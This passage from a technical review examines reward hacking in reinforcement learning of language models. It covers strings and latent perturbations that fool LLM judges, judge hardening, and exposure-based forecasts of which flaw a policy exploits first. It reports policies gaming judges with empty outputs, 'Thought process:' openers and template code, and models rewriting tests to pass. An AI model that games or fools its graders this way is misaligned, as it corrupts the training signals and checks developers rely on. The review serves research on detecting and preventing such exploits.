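A low result also depends on which strings the test uses. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to resist their kind of attack, and it passed almost nothing when they tested it with their ten strings. Li and colleagues' larger pool fooled that judge on 2% to 10% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

### Three tests of the same kind of judge

AdvJudge-Zero searches for strings of one to seven tokens to which a language model assigns a high probability at the start of a response, and keeps those that change a judge's verdict from "No" to "Yes". Li and colleagues, who developed the method, ran the search on six general-purpose models acting as judges, using four maths and reasoning datasets. They also tested the resulting strings on four models specialized for grading.

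In the *replacement* test, the string takes the place of the whole response. This test gave miss rates above 90% for nearly every combination of general-purpose judge and dataset, and the two exceptions were 69% and 79%. Since the response contains no solution, the string must be causing the error. Strings found on a 3-billion-parameter model also worked on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Without the strings, that model gave 38% of a set of poor responses a score of 4 or more. The best strings of each length raised this to 81% on average.

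In the *append* test, the experimenters made a wrong answer by putting the answer to a different question in a short phrase such as "Therefore, ...", then added one string at the end. Without a string, the judges passed at most 2% of these answers. With the strings, Omni-Judge, a maths grader built on Llama, passed 58.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B passed 27.5%. No Qwen or Gemma judge passed more than 23%. The wrong answers were single lines, so the rates could differ for full derivations.

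The third test trained a policy against the judge without showing the policy any strings. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. It produced 8,000 outputs over 500 steps of GRPO, and Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly passed at least 200 of those outputs.

| Judge | Miss rate, string replaces answer | Miss rate, string added to wrong answer | Training without strings |
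|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% on all four datasets | 23.0% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed on MATH, 3 of 10 on GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 49% to 99.8% | 58.1% | No collapse |
| General-verifier | 0% to 4% | Not tested | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

The static results poorly predicted the training results. Omni-Judge had the highest miss rate in the append test, but the policy never exploited it. Most of the strings that fool Omni-Judge contain formatting markers, such as the one that opens the assistant's turn in Llama's chat format. The policy didn't write those strings, and Omni-Judge correctly rejected the empty and garbled responses that the policy did write. The strings may have been absent partly because the policy was a Qwen model, whose chat format uses different markers. If so, Omni-Judge could be much less safe with a Llama policy.

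General-verifier looked nearly perfect in the replacement test, but it failed in every training run, wrongly passing about half of the outputs. This judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When the policy's response broke off before reaching an answer, the judge supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then accepted it. The replacement test had not included truncated solutions, and its strings came from searches on other models. Ten strings that imitated the headings in the judge's prompt fooled it on 32% of MATH problems, but only 1% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

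Even for Qwen3-30B, where both kinds of test found a serious weakness, the weaknesses were mostly different. Across the 20 training runs, the judge wrongly passed 13,190 outputs, and 88% of them were empty. A single GSM8K run produced 5,629 of these false passes, so the percentage depends heavily on a few runs. The string search could not have found the weakness to empty outputs because it only tried strings of at least one token. Testers can easily add empty, truncated and repetitive responses to a static test, and these results suggest that every static test should include them.

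### Which strings a policy could write

Perplexity roughly indicates how often a policy might produce a string. A string of $k$ tokens with perplexity $P$ has probability $P^{-k}$. For the three-token strings that Li and colleagues built by following gradients, this probability is $10^{-18}$ or less. For a three-token string with a perplexity of 10, which is within the range of the AdvJudge-Zero strings, it is one in a thousand, so a run of 8,000 outputs would contain the string about eight times.

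This calculation tends to overstate how likely the strings are, because it leaves out the chance that the policy stops writing right after one, which it must do for the string to count as the whole response. It also uses perplexities from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rather than from the policy. The Omni-Judge result shows that a low perplexity under one model doesn't guarantee that another model will write the string.

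*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies of reward models, in which reward hacking mostly exploited superficial features of meaningful text. But as training damages the policy, its starting habits become a worse guide to what it will write. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, then repeated a programming term dozens of times, and by step 170 was writing nothing.

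If the strings that fool a judge are mostly formatting markers, the developer may be able to remove them before the response reaches the judge. To test how much this would help, Li and colleagues discarded every string that contained a marker, a role name, a word such as "answer", or a verdict. In the replacement test, Omni-Judge's miss rate on strings from other model families fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words fool it too. "Okay," alone worked on 50% to 87% of wrong responses. A developer can't filter out such words without also deleting them from good answers.

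### Hardening the judge

Strings that fool a judge can also be used to train a better one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in casual wording, which the judge had to accept. The other half were a mix of bare strings, ordinary wrong answers, and strings inside plausible solutions. The judge had to reject all of these.

Hardening cut Qwen3-30B's miss rate on strings from other model families from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted nearly all correct answers. When the experimenters repeated the training runs with the hardened judge, none of the ten MATH runs or ten GSM8K runs collapsed, compared with five and three before. The median number of false passes per run fell from 168 to 40 on MATH and from 86 to 17 on GSM8K. The number of empty responses that passed also fell, from 11,594 to 74, even though the pool had not included that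 exploit.

Policies can have problems without collapsing. Hardening the judge removed most of the reward for degenerate outputs, but two of the ten policies trained with it on MATH still ended up writing fewer than 30 words per response. The 200-output threshold for a collapse can also miss errors. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the original judge received 96, 164 and 191 false passes in three runs. None of these runs counts as a collapse, but about 15% of the rewarded outputs were wrong.

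The hardened judge still had weaknesses. A second search with a different random seed produced 3,954 new strings, and for about 10% of prompts, at least one of them fooled the judge. The larger pool probably explains part of the rise from 0.4%. Li and colleagues did not harden the judge again on the new strings. All of their training runs used GRPO on maths.

With Omni-Judge, the choice of strings mattered much more. Its pool was mostly variations on a few kinds of string. A judge hardened on a random sample from the pool had a miss rate of 32% on strings from other families, slightly worse than the original 30%. Li and colleagues then sorted the strings into nine classes by how they worked and gave each class equal weight, which reduced the miss rate to 10%.

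Small training sets gave more extreme results. Ten strings spread across the classes lowered the miss rate to 4%, while the ten that fooled the judge most often raised it to 98%. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the exact values may not be reliable. Still, fine-tuning on the most successful attacks, which seems the natural choice, made this judge far worse at catching attacks it hadn't seen. A developer who retested only on the training strings would not notice the damage, because the judge missed about 1% of them.

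### Perturbing activations

A tester can also alter the numbers inside the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a model into an early part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those activations into an output. A *latent attack* adds a perturbation $\delta$ between the two, choosing the one that makes the output most wrong:

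$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. Activations vary continuously, unlike text, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly, which saves a lot of computation. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven attacks, using 600 forward passes to build a latent attack and at least 5,120 for a standard gradient-guided text attack.

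The worst case is easy to calculate for a linear probe, which scores an activation vector $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$. The perturbation of size $\epsilon$ that lowers the score most points directly against $w$ and lowers it by $\epsilon\|w\|$. A random perturbation of the same size typically changes the score by only $\epsilon\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. Qwen2.5-7B's activation vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so the worst direction is about 60 times as effective as a typical random one.

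Li and colleagues measured how strings that fooled the Qwen2.5-7B judge shifted its final activation. The judge's verdict is also a linear function of that activation. The average shift had a cosine of 0.175 with the direction that favours "Yes", about ten times what a random direction would give. An attacker who alters the activation directly could move it more than five times as far in that direction with a shift of the same size. The measurement covers only strings that worked, so it doesn't show how easily text can move the activation in general.

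Ordinary variation in text changes activations too. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on text with typos that were not designed to fool them. A typo changes the activations sharply at the affected token, but the effect fades over the tokens that follow. Probes that combined many positions lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy to isolated typos, and about 3.8 points when typos were spread through the text. For a probe that reads a single position, adding a short suffix and reading the activation there removed 95% of the accuracy loss, which was much better than training the probe on text with typos.

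### Activations that no text can produce

The main objection to latent attacks is that they can put the model into states it would never reach by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. A model can accept only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the activations those prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space. They proved, under assumptions that ordinary models should meet, that a steered activation almost surely matches none of these points. They warn against treating a successful steering attack as evidence that some prompt could do the same.

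The theorem concerns exact matches, but a text can evade a monitor without one. If a latent attack pushes a score well past the threshold, a text that produces roughly the same activation will also evade the monitor. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models and found none that came close, but a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

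The theorem also assumes that the model's weights don't change. A policy in training can learn to produce different activations for the same text, as happened when Wong and colleagues penalized their policy with a probe. A state that no text can produce today may therefore become reachable later in training. This is a reason to take latent tests of a probe on such a policy more seriously than those of a judge, whose weights usually stay fixed.

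A latent attack should give a pessimistic bound on the monitor's performance, because it can change the activations in every way that text can, and in other ways too. This holds only if the limit $\epsilon$ is large enough to include the shifts that text can cause and the attacker finds the worst perturbation. In practice, either condition can fail, which can make a model look safer than it is.

Che and colleagues tested how well attacks on a model's internals predict the success of attacks through text. They trained 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover it with five text attacks and six attacks on activations or weights. The success of the activation attack correlated with that of the text attacks, but it was not a reliable upper bound on what they could recover. Fine-tuning the weights came much closer to providing one. The better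 of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a private attack from AISI on 60. These models were trained to suppress knowledge rather than to judge outputs, so the figures may not carry over to monitors.

### Latent adversarial training

*Adversarial training* attacks a model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Its latent version applies the attack to the activations:

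$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

For each example, the inner step finds a harmful perturbation, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, in 2018 or earlier. Casper and colleagues wanted to use it against failures that developers have not foreseen. They reasoned that a perturbation inside the network might trigger a failure even when nobody knows an input that would.

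In one experiment, they trained a monitor to detect descriptions of people being injured. They compared latent training with training on perturbed *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and tested both on deceptive texts that people had written. Latent training gave a slightly better balance between accuracy on normal text and accuracy on the deceptive texts. The overall gain was about 1%, compared with 68% for image classification. In some experiments on text generation, both methods made a model more vulnerable to a hidden trigger that the experimenters had planted earlier.

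Later work developed a targeted version, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes as directing the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. Researchers are still reducing the computation the method needs, for example by updating only a small set of added weights, as in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026).

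*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent assessment of latent adversarial training. It reports attacks on versions of Llama3-8B using requests for harmful content. The training cut the success rate of a gradient-guided attack from 39% to 9%, and of an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt from 99% to 0%. A third attack used a text diffusion model to write natural-looking prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. It succeeded on 98% of the harmful behaviours with the original model and 94% after latent adversarial training. The training also reduced the model's compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous, from 66% to 44%.

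Hu and colleagues attribute this to a gap in coverage. Latent adversarial training protects a region around each training example, but a request in a different style, such as the past tense, may lie outside all these regions. When Hu and colleagues combined perturbations with a wide range of prompts from the diffusion model, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours, compared with 94% for latent adversarial training.

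These experiments tested whether models refuse harmful requests, but the same gap would be a serious problem for a monitor whose scores shape training, because the policy writes its own fluent text and nothing keeps that text close to the monitor's training examples. Perturbing activations isn't always better than using text, though. *SecPO* (2026), on defending models against malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, tried six ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with perturbed embeddings, and none improved on training with a fixed set of text attacks.

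### When a static test is worth running

A static test is most informative about outside attackers, because they also change an output and see whether the monitor accepts it. The test should match the attacker's access and needs. If the attacker has to preserve a payload, the append test is more relevant than the replacement test, and the pool should include strings of gibberish. An attacker who can submit only text can't apply a latent perturbation, so a monitor that fails a latent test may still be adequate against that attacker.

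For worst-case estimates, passing a strong latent or fine-tuning attack is better evidence than passing a text attack of similar effort. Che and colleagues also found that combining different kinds of attack best predicted a model's worst result under text attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using text attacks alone and 0.83 when the set could include attacks on the model's internals.

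Static tests also produce examples for hardening the monitor, and hardening can improve the policies later trained against it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point than those trained with the original, and an LLM judge preferred their responses. The most heavily hardened reward model produced better policies than the original despite scoring slightly worse on ordinary validation data, so selecting a reward model by validation score alone would have ruled it out.

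*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find responses that the reward model overrates, then uses them to harden the reward model. These responses are more likely than strings from a separate search to resemble what a policy would write in training, but they still depend on the policy used to find them.

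## Predicting which flaw the policy will find first

Static tests can uncover dozens of flaws in a monitor, but a policy in training may exploit only one or two of them. A developer who can predict which flaw the policy will exploit first knows what to repair before training and what to watch for during it. The prediction must account for the policy as well as the monitor, because a flaw like Omni-Judge's weakness to formatting markers does no harm if the policy never writes those markers.

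### Flaws that training found unaided

Zhao and colleagues had a training run collapse into short openers such as "Thought process:", which is how they first noticed that LLM judges accept such phrases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, reports that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

The policy could have used other strings. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same judge on a set of general questions, it passed "Thought process:" 67% of the time, "Solution" 69% of the time and the Chinese word for "solution" 68% of the time. A full stop or a blank space passed about half the time. The rates for the English and Chinese openers are too similar to explain why the policy settled on English ones. It probably did so because it already began many of its answers that way.

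*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found a different kind of flaw. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which AI agents run errands on a simulated phone, such as updating contacts or answering questions about a calendar. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a list of correct ones, ignoring those that only read information. It checks details such as an email's ID by exact match and uses an LLM judge for free text. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong answers. In the published example, the agent's message has template code where a contact's name should be.

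The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the verifier checks only the final answer to the user, so the agent had just one judgement to get past. Froger and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a style check that was the same for every task, and they saw no reward hacking in later experiments.

A third case shows how badly a static test can predict what training will exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems using two verifiers, a small off-the-shelf model and a version of it that fine-tuning had made more accurate at grading. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward jumped while the score from a more trusted grader, GPT-4o, fell. The policy was writing a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish.

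The policy never exploited the off-the-shelf verifier, although in static tests that verifier had accepted gibberish about twice as often as the other verifier (20.8% against 10.6%) and bare symbols nearly as often (23.6% against 29.5%). Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit it.

### Calculating exposure

A pattern's exposure combines its propensity $p$, which is how often the starting policy writes it, with its miss rate $m$. If each training step samples $N$ outputs, the expected number of rewards that the pattern earns per step is

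$$E = N \times p \times m.$$

*Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses this number as the pattern's exposure and proposes that the policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training samples 256 outputs per step and the judge has two flaws. The pattern that exploits the first flaw makes up 2% of the policy's outputs and passes 61% of the time, so it is rewarded $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1$ times per step. The pattern that exploits the second makes up only 0.5% of outputs but passes 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. A static test would rank the second flaw as more serious, but the first pattern is rewarded almost three times as often.

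In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited a flaw was 1.92. The first pattern is above that level and the second is below it. The level applies to runs of 300 steps with 256 outputs per step, and a longer run would give rarer flaws more time to earn rewards.

The relevant miss rate is the one for the text the policy actually writes. Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's miss rate could differ from its category's average by up to 67 percentage points. This may explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. The two verifiers had similar average miss rates across many bare symbols, but the fine-tuned one accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the off-the-shelf one on only 13%.

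### A test with seeded flaws

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 kinds of fake answer, most of which came from Huang and colleagues. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted a typical example of each kind on 471 problems.

The policy almost never wrote these fake answers by itself. To raise its propensity to do so, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with fakes (*seeding*). Each kind of fake made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages across them, so a fake's propensity changed from version to version while each judge's miss rate stayed the same. They then sampled each version thousands of times to measure the propensities, and recorded every exposure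 before training began.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs. In 24 of them, they trained all three versions of the policy with each of four judges, on both a hard and an easy set of problems. In nine more, they trained the three versions with each of three other judges on hard problems only. The last three runs used policies without seeding. They counted a flaw as exploited when the share of outputs that were fakes of that kind, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

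Policies exploited a flaw in 12 runs. In all 12, the first flaw they exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of miss rate and propensity. That flaw had the highest miss rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest miss rate nor the highest propensity.

Miss rate alone was much better at separating the flaws that policies exploited from those they did not. When one exploited and one unexploited flaw were picked at random from the first 24 runs, the exploited flaw had the higher miss rate about 94% of the time and the higher exposure about 97% of the time. Exposure therefore helps most when a judge has several serious flaws and the developer wants to know which one the policy will exploit first.

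Policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges, so a judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to whether it would be exploited. When Lyu and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' two verifiers on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier (97.9% accurate) in all three runs and the off-the-shelf verifier (93.3% accurate) in only one.

The seeding also gives some direct evidence that propensity matters. In the first 24 runs, each dose had 112 chances to produce an exploited flaw. Policies exploited none of the fakes seeded at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. This trend just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The 12 successful predictions are also weaker evidence than 12 independent successes would be, because those runs started from only three versions of the policy.

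### Predictions with a date attached

Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests in which propensity and miss rate predicted different flaws. They seeded each policy with only two kinds of fake, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Before training, they recorded their predictions of which one the policy would exploit first and when. They ran each pair twice, and the table gives both results.

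| Judge | Fake answer | Propensity | Miss rate | Exposure | Step when exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Appeal to expertise | 2.1%, 2.2% | 61% | 3.33, 3.37 | 60, 50 |
| | Claim of proof without a proof | 0.6%, 0.4% | 90% | 1.35, 0.89 | never, 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5%, 2.6% | 69% | 4.33, 4.55 | 40, 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7%, 0.6% | 86% | 1.46, 1.24 | 50, 170 |
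| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof without a proof | 1.4%, 1.6% | 90% | 3.23, 3.66 | 60, 50 |
| | Imitation system message | 1.9%, 2.0% | 30% | 1.43, 1.55 | never, never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the fake with the higher exposure. Predicting from miss rate alone would have been wrong in the first four runs, and predicting from propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two.

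The dates came from a curve that Lyu and colleagues had fitted to the main runs. If $E$ is a flaw's exposure, the policy begins to exploit it at about step

$$t \approx 281 \times E^{-1.03},$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. The two invented flaws would take about 87 and 240 steps. The likely reason for this relationship is that a flaw needs a certain number of rewards before it spreads. In the main runs, flaws had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they met the definition of exploitation.

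All six dates fell inside their predicted windows, but the windows were wide. The window for one prediction of step 82, for example, ran from step 44 to step 153. The policies also exploited the flaws earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, because GRPO had raised the fakes' frequency faster than in the main runs. A developer who uses such a curve should start watching for exploitation well before the predicted date.

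In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier run but added a rule that rejected one kind of fake, as a developer might to patch a known flaw. Exposure predicted the next flaw in three of the four runs, while miss rate predicted it in none. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the fake that the policy had exploited first in the earlier run, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had the first.

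In the run where exposure failed, its prediction was the imitation system message. The judge passed that fake 30% of the time, only slightly more than the 26% of the policy's outputs it was already passing overall.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

The 12 main runs in which the policy learned to exploit a flaw all used the hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems in five to seven of eight. In runs on the easy problems, the policy never learned to exploit even flaws with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were no stricter on the easy problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the fakes in both sets during the first ten steps.

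The difference probably comes from how GRPO compares each output with the rest of its group. Lyu and colleagues used groups of eight. If the judge passes a share $q$ of a group, each passing output has an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges passed about 21% of outputs on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. Putting these averages into the formula gives an advantage of 1.8 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. Training therefore reinforces a false pass about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

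A weaker push could mean only that the policy takes longer to exploit the flaw. But the judge also rejects some of the fakes, and each rejection makes that kind of fake less likely. Averaged over passes and rejections, a fake with miss rate $m$ has an advantage proportional to

$$\frac{m - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For a fake that passes 61% of the time, this quantity is 0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. On easy problems, the fake passes slightly less often than the policy's usual answers, so training discourages it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity. The product also ranked every first flaw correctly in the main runs, and was better than exposure at predicting that flaws on easy problems would stay rare. It needs only one extra measurement, the share of the starting policy's outputs that the judge passes.

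Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantage of a passing output is then $1 - q$, or 0.79 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones, so most of the gap remains. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on hard and easy sets from a single source. If difficulty is the main explanation, a developer can't do much about it, because a policy has little to learn from problems it already solves.

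### How a second flaw takes over

In three of the first four runs in the table, the policy later exploited the other fake too, and by step 300 that fake had replaced the first. Its exposure at the start had been between 0.89 and 1.46, so the 1.92 level is of little use for predicting which flaws will spread after the first one.

The group comparison also explains this. When the judge passes only about a fifth of the outputs, both fakes pass more often than average. But once most of the outputs are "{", the average pass rate approaches 69%, the rate at which the judge passes "{". The policy is then rewarded for moving away from "{" only if it writes something that passes more often, such as "Thought process:" at 86%. In all six of Lyu and colleagues' runs with a second exploited flaw, the second flaw had a higher miss rate than the first. The policy also has to keep writing the second fake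 for the switch to happen. In one run it had stopped, and the first fake remained.

Exposure helps predict which flaws the policy will find early in a run, but miss rate becomes more important later. A developer who has time to repair several flaws should include those with very high miss rates, even if the starting policy rarely writes outputs that exploit them.

### Seeded runs and spontaneous collapses

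The seeding is the main reason to be cautious about these results. Of 174,760 answers from the original policy, only 19 were fakes of any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. The three runs without seeding produced no exploitation. Extending the timing curve to an exposure of 0.03 gives a wait of about 10,000 steps, but nobody has tested the curve anywhere near that far.

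Fine-tuning data can contain cheating by accident, so seeding is less artificial than it seems. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 solutions to an arithmetic puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed a test. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test. Without this data, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on it, two of the other six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in 80% to 90% of their outputs at the peak, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

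The data may also affect how a model cheats. After the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, changed the puzzle's target number. Both methods earn the reward, so a natural explanation is that the models were inclined toward different methods, although they also differ in size.

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were fakes, spread over 14 kinds. The six runs with two fakes, at 3% to 3.8%, are closer to what could happen by accident in practice.

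But policies have also collapsed with no seeding at all. Zhao and colleagues' policy did so, as did Huang and colleagues', and five of the ten policies that Li and colleagues trained on one maths dataset. These cases don't contradict the exposure account, because nobody measured exposure before those runs, but they do show that the very low natural rates in Lyu and colleagues' experiments are not typical of every setup. There are several possible reasons:

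- Some flaws are close to what policies already write. A reasoning opener is the first line of many ordinary answers, so the policy only has to stop early.
- Some runs last longer. Huang and colleagues' collapse came at about step 450, and Lyu and colleagues stopped at step 300.
- A policy's habits can change during training, as in Li and colleagues' run that ended in empty outputs, so its propensity at the start may be a poor guide.

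The Gaia2 agent's code also became more complex as training went on. If simpler code sometimes fooled the judge, the agent could have reached the final exploit in stages, and a sample from the starting policy might not have contained it.

An audit of the starting policy can also miss rare patterns. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a pattern absent from 4,000 samples could still have an exposure of up to 0.19, which is negligible over 300 steps but, by their timing curve, could matter after about 1,500. Because they tested a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 14 known kinds of fake, they can't say how often a larger policy would find one not on the list. The wider literature has a similar gap, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies that Gupta and Joshi count use a Qwen model.

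### What exposure leaves out

A pattern that tends to accompany correct answers also spreads as the policy gets better at the task, which exposure misses because it treats a flaw as separate from the task. Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). Their verifier graded answers correctly, except that it also accepted any output containing a chosen three-token phrase. Whichever phrase they chose always passed, so the miss rate could not explain why some phrases spread and others didn't. Common phrases generally took over. Rare phrases that tended to appear in correct answers could also spread, while rare phrases associated with wrong answers became rarer and did no damage.

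*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to follow instructions and answer health questions, with a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight setups, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to find in the other two.

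The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if that feature had often appeared in good answers early in training. On the instruction-following task, certain favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, and the policy exploited them from step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 478. Six start dates are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily check whether a suspicious pattern is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

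High exposure also doesn't guarantee that a flaw will spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on Python problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count measures propensity and miss rate together and requires no list of known flaws. It predicted which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

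The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow over 400 steps. On new problems, the model trained with the original tests finished only 0.20 percentage points behind one trained with the larger set. This is probably because each wrong program works on only one problem, so rewarding it doesn't teach the policy anything it can use on others. In contrast, a fake such as "{" can pass on hundreds of problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this difference by varying how many prompts accept the same wrong answer while keeping the miss rate fixed.

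## Estimating how far optimization will push the flaw

A policy that has found a flaw may go on to use it in a few percent of its outputs or in nearly all of them. The simplest forecast comes from the ideal solution under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With a monitor that awards only 0 or 1, this acts as a filter, and the outputs that pass keep their original proportions. Suppose that on one prompt, 40% of the starting policy's outputs are right and pass, 5% are wrong and pass, and the monitor rejects the other 55%. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) filters more completely:

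| Outputs | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, pass | 40% | 61% | 76% | 89% |
| Wrong, pass | 5% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Rejected | 55% | 31% | 14% | 0% |

Among the outputs that pass, right ones outnumber wrong ones by 8 to 1 in every column. Wrong outputs that pass still more than double, from 5% to 11% of all outputs, even though the policy has not become any better at fooling the monitor. Full filtering multiplies their share by 1 over the starting pass rate, which here is 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

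Training is still worthwhile in this example because it cuts the total share of wrong outputs from 60% to 11%. However, the monitor now catches none of the remaining errors, so its miss rate has risen from 8% (5 out of 60) to 100%.

If the result of training matches this forecast, the policy *inherited* its evasion from the starting policy. If wrong outputs make up a larger share of passing outputs than they did at the start, training *amplified* the evasion.

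### Why averages over prompts mislead

The filter works on each prompt separately, so a forecast from average figures can be badly wrong. Suppose the 40%, 5% and 55% are averages over two prompts. On the easy prompt, 80% of outputs are right and pass, and 2% are wrong and pass. On the hard prompt, no outputs are right, and 8% are wrong and pass. After full filtering, 2% of outputs are wrong on the easy prompt and 100% are wrong on the hard one, because only wrong outputs pass there. The average across the two prompts is 51%, while the forecast from the average figures is 11%.

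Something like this may explain a result in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on its verdicts. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that the judge passed from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%.

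At the start, about 28% of the passing answers were right, so a forecast based on averages would have accuracy rise to 28%. But if the policy almost never solved most of the problems, filtering could only replace unconvincing wrong answers with convincing ones on those problems. Zhou also found the same kind of inflation in code and competition maths without training, by selecting the best of several outputs. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

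Zhou derives a ceiling on this gap. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $m$ the judge's miss rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\,m - a f \;\le\; 1 - a.$$

The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so an accurate policy has little room to inflate its score.

| Policy and task | Starting accuracy | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
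| 4B, maths, little reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B, maths, little reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B, maths, written reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

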